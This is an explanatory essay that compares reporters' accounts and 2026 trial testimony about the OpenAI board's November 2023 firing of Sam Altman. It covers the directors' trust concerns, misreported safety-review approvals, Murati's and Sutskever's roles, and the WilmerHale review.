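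In recorded testimony shown to the jury, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She blamed Altman for a "toxic culture of lying", Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Sutskever, who had been on the board since well before the firing and had voted with the other directors, called the process "rushed". When Eddy asked why, he said the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

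### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo began cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that." Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

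Press reports of Altman's testimony focus on his history with Musk and don't include a reply to each incident the directors described. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors. Hao had to write without Altman's version of the disputed conversations, and the trial provided little of it.

### Inside the crisis weekend

The exhibits show in detail how Murati changed sides. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, from the early evening of Sunday 19 November to the following morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," she replied. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. She had supplied some of those reasons herself, but she does not mention this in the messages Field quotes.

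Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati, whose signature was first on the letter, thought it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". That Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign. She also urged Nadella to make a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to its rivals.

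Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in Altman's firing. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about its reasons.

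At least from that Sunday onward, the texts are consistent with Murati's 2024 statement that she never supported the board's actions. They are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. She may have discussed it without wanting the board to do it, or changed her mind when she saw what followed.

Sutskever reversed himself much as Hao describes. He testified that he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed" otherwise. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever "definitely" did not think so at that point.

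A skeptic could also attribute Sutskever's actions to money. A text from Lightcap during the crisis implied that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. His lawyer would not let him say what he had thought it was worth.

Sutskever also described a proposal, not mentioned in Hao's article, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the other directors about it on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, but he did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. At the trial he again confirmed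 that the talks had taken place.

Eddy had already asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever's testimony does not support the suspicion Eddy's questions might raise, that the directors removed Altman to help a competitor. The merger proposal he described came after the firing, when investors and staff were already pressing the board to reverse itself, and the talks lasted only "extremely briefly."

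## Other reporters' accounts and the replies of those involved

### Keach Hagey's version

In late March 2025, before Hao's article appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, that told much of the same story. The excerpt drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Hagey's was one of the two books that OpenAI agreed to take part in, so she had the access to Altman that OpenAI refused Hao, but her account of the firing is no more favorable to him than Hao's.

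Hao's article mentions a breach of the DSB's rules, and Hagey gives the details. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) describes the unapproved GPT-4 test in India as the model's first use outside OpenAI's controlled environment and says the directors heard of it informally. Since Microsoft ran the test, the complaint against Altman was mainly that he kept quiet about it. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" the test, but failing to report it does not mean he permitted it.

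Hagey reports that the board took months, starting in the summer of 2023, to find out that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund and that he owned it temporarily, for tax reasons. If that is true, he did OpenAI little financial harm, but he had still left the directors to discover the arrangement themselves. The India test had troubled directors since the previous winter, so Al-Sibai gives the discovery too much weight in treating it as the root cause of the firing.

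Hagey also gives a more serious account of Altman's reaction to Murati's criticism. Hao writes in her book that he became cold and distant, while Hagey's excerpt describes him bringing the head of human resources to his one-on-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she said she would not take her feedback to the board. These are probably the meetings Sutskever listed under retaliation in his memo. If Hagey is right about the purpose, Altman was pressing a senior officer to withhold information from the board, which supervised him.

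Both reporters think the directors' silence caused the firing to fail, but Hagey explains why they stayed silent. Much of their evidence came from Murati, and they felt they could not disclose it without exposing her. Mowshowitz points out that this does not explain why they kept their reasons from Murati herself when they asked her to become interim chief executive. At one meeting, Murati, the source they were protecting, joined other executives in threatening to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

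Hagey supports Hao's claim about the role of money, for which Hao relied on private conversations. Hagey said in an interview summarized in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* that "the employees were looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their equity would be worthless without Altman.

### What The New Yorker added

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their New Yorker investigation in April 2026, a month before jurors heard Murati's testimony. They interviewed more than 100 people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman does business, spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and read Sutskever's memos. In a passage quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they describe memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One allegation was that Altman had offered two people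 the same job. The reporters found no single damning act, and in Hao's account Sutskever had warned Toner not to expect one.

Farrow and Marantz put Sutskever's material at about 70 pages, while he testified that his memo was 52 pages. The figures probably don't conflict, because the larger one seems to include a separate memo he wrote about Brockman.

Their most useful find is the Slack message that Jason Kwon, the general counsel, sent when Murati checked Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." The message is a written record from the time that supports Murati's later testimony. It is milder than the version in summaries of Hagey's excerpt, where the lawyer flatly denies saying it. Kwon's words are consistent with Altman having misunderstood him. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

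The investigation also describes how the directors learned of the earlier safety problems. After a board meeting in December 2022, Toner asked for documents on the GPT-4 enhancements. She found that the DSB had not approved two of them: a feature that let users fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) and its use as a personal assistant. Hagey gives the same count. As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Farrow and Marantz call the product tested there an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Hagey calls it GPT-4. Mowshowitz identifies it as Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, so both accounts almost certainly describe the same test.

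Hao attributes Altman's return to the board's silence, the employees' fears and Microsoft's offer. Farrow and Marantz put more weight on a campaign that Altman ran from his house, with advisers including Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane. Thrive, the venture firm behind the pending share sale, suspended its investment within hours and suggested that it would invest only if Altman returned. Colleagues called and pleaded with employees who hesitated to sign the letter. According to one person with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman said he did not recall this. If he did say it, Murati had a reason to change sides that neither she nor Hao mentions.

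### Three accounts with some of the same sources

Hao, Hagey, and Farrow and Marantz agree on most of the main events, but their witnesses overlapped. Only four directors voted to fire Altman. Hao and Hagey both follow the crucial phone calls largely from Toner's end, and an unnamed director who received Sutskever's memos speaks at length in Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article. Mowshowitz, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that Murati was a source for Hagey. Farrow and Marantz also cite Hagey's and Hao's books, so they knew what the earlier reporters had found.

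The accounts' agreement about Murati's grievances is therefore weak evidence, because each version could have come from her or from the screenshots she gave Sutskever. Their agreement about the winter of 2022 is stronger evidence, because it did not depend on either of them. Toner checked the approvals against documents, and McCauley first heard about India from an employee. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker on the record that the missing review in India "just was kind of completely ignored".

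### Toner's account and Murati's denial

In May 2024, Toner publicly named most of the incidents that reporters later documented. She said that after she published her academic paper, Altman lied to other directors to "push me off the board". By her account, the dispute over the paper confirmed a decision that the directors were close to making, as they were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Fortune noted that a reader might dismiss her remarks as sour grapes, but that they followed damaging accusations from others, including Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's safety research.

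Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He cited the WilmerHale review and said more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not dispute any particular incident. The employees' support shows that the firing was unpopular, but most of them could not have known what Altman had told the board.

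In March 2024, Murati said that she had given feedback when asked and had never supported the firing. Later accounts support only part of this. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Hagey's findings contradict Murati's statement because she helped gather evidence for months. But Hagey also reports that Sutskever called Toner and suggested that Toner talk to Murati, which fits Murati's claim that the board came to her. In Hao's book, however, Murati made the first contact.

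By 2026 Murati was more willing to defend what she had said. "The board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing," she told Farrow and Marantz, adding that all of it was accurate. She still did not say she had wanted Altman fired.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI announced the result of the review in March 2024 in about 800 words. According to the company, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI said the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, and faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman soon rejoined the board.

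Farrow and Marantz learned that the full report, which critics had faulted OpenAI for not publishing, did not exist. People involved told them that the lawyers had briefed only Taylor and Larry Summers, and only orally. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. Some said that investigators had at first failed to contact important figures, and one employee said they had asked about the crisis but not about Altman's record of honesty. By this account, much of the work was a search for clear criminality.

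Some of the lawyers replied that the review was independent and "followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor said the oral briefings had made a written report unnecessary. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

Even taken at face value, WilmerHale's finding that the board did not have to remove Altman does not mean that firing him was wrong, because a board may remove a chief executive without being required to. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the lawyers examined the misreported approvals and judged them minor, or spent little time on them.

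### Whether the firing was about safety

Readers of Hagey's excerpt drew opposite conclusions from it. According to The Decoder, it strengthened the case that safety concerns were central to the firing. Mowshowitz, who worries a lot about advanced AI, concluded that the directors had fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct and that his allies had invented the story of a safety plot. The Decoder and Mowshowitz mean different things by safety. A director can object to a false statement about a safety review without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

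In this narrower sense, the directors had a good case. They were supposed to oversee risky releases, and they depended on Altman for most of what they knew about them. If he misreported what the DSB had approved, they could not do that job. They also had warnings from outside Murati and Sutskever's circle. After GPT-4's release, Leike emailed board members that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and that it ranked safety behind products and research.

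Altman's defenders think the directors turned management complaints into a crisis. The investor Ron Conway said a "rogue board" had mistreated Altman. Sue Yoon, a former director, called the board "J.V. people", meaning a junior team. She thought Altman came to believe his own sales pitches and was not a "Machiavellian villain". Altman offered a similar explanation, telling Farrow and Marantz that early in his career he had been "too much of a conflict avoider". On this view, he told people what they wanted to hear and needed closer supervision.

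The timing of the incidents supports Altman's defenders. The best-documented safety incidents the directors cited happened in the winter of 2022, and the directors kept Altman for most of another year. According to Farrow and Marantz, none of the lapses caused a security crisis. Much of the evidence the directors received just before the firing came from Murati, and Sutskever later admitted he had not checked it. The alleged misquoting of McCauley, another late incident, was better supported, but it concerned a board seat rather than model safety.

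The directors could reasonably answer that old incidents looked worse once two senior executives described the same habits from inside the company. But Mowshowitz goes too far when he says that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying. The directors could have been honest and still have trusted secondhand claims too readily. Mowshowitz concedes that they carried out the firing badly, and few people on either side defend how they did it.

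### Hao's replies

OpenAI and Altman do not appear to have answered Hao's account of the firing point by point, but her own remarks give more reason to question it. Her article mainly emphasizes Altman's conduct. In an interview recorded the same month, Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she instead explained the firing as a clash over how fast to build and release AGI between "boomers," who expected it to bring utopia, and "doomers," who expected it to destroy humanity. Big Think likewise summarized the opening of her book as the story of an ideological rift.

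The objection Mowshowitz raised before Hao's article came out applies to this version. Altman's allies also blamed ideology, specifically effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good whose members include many people worried about AI. The two main insiders, Murati and Sutskever, do not fit the factions well either. Murati built products, and Hao wrote in a passage quoted by Slashdot that Sutskever struck people around him as "both boomer and doomer".

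Hao has replied to the related criticism that she dwells too much on personalities. She told Cadwalladr that she profiles leaders partly to show how often "rivalries, ego, personal matters" drive their decisions. But she said that replacing a bad leader with a good one would not solve the problem she cares about, which is how much power the position carries. Her reply does not settle whether the directors acted over ideology or over Altman's honesty.

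After the Musk trial, Hao said she was glad to see many of her findings come out in court. Her interviewer, in a piece reposted as Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), wrote that the trial had left Hao feeling vindicated. The testimony bore out much of her reporting. But Murati described her own complaints as management problems, which supports the article's emphasis on Altman's conduct better than it supports the idea of a war between boomers and doomers.
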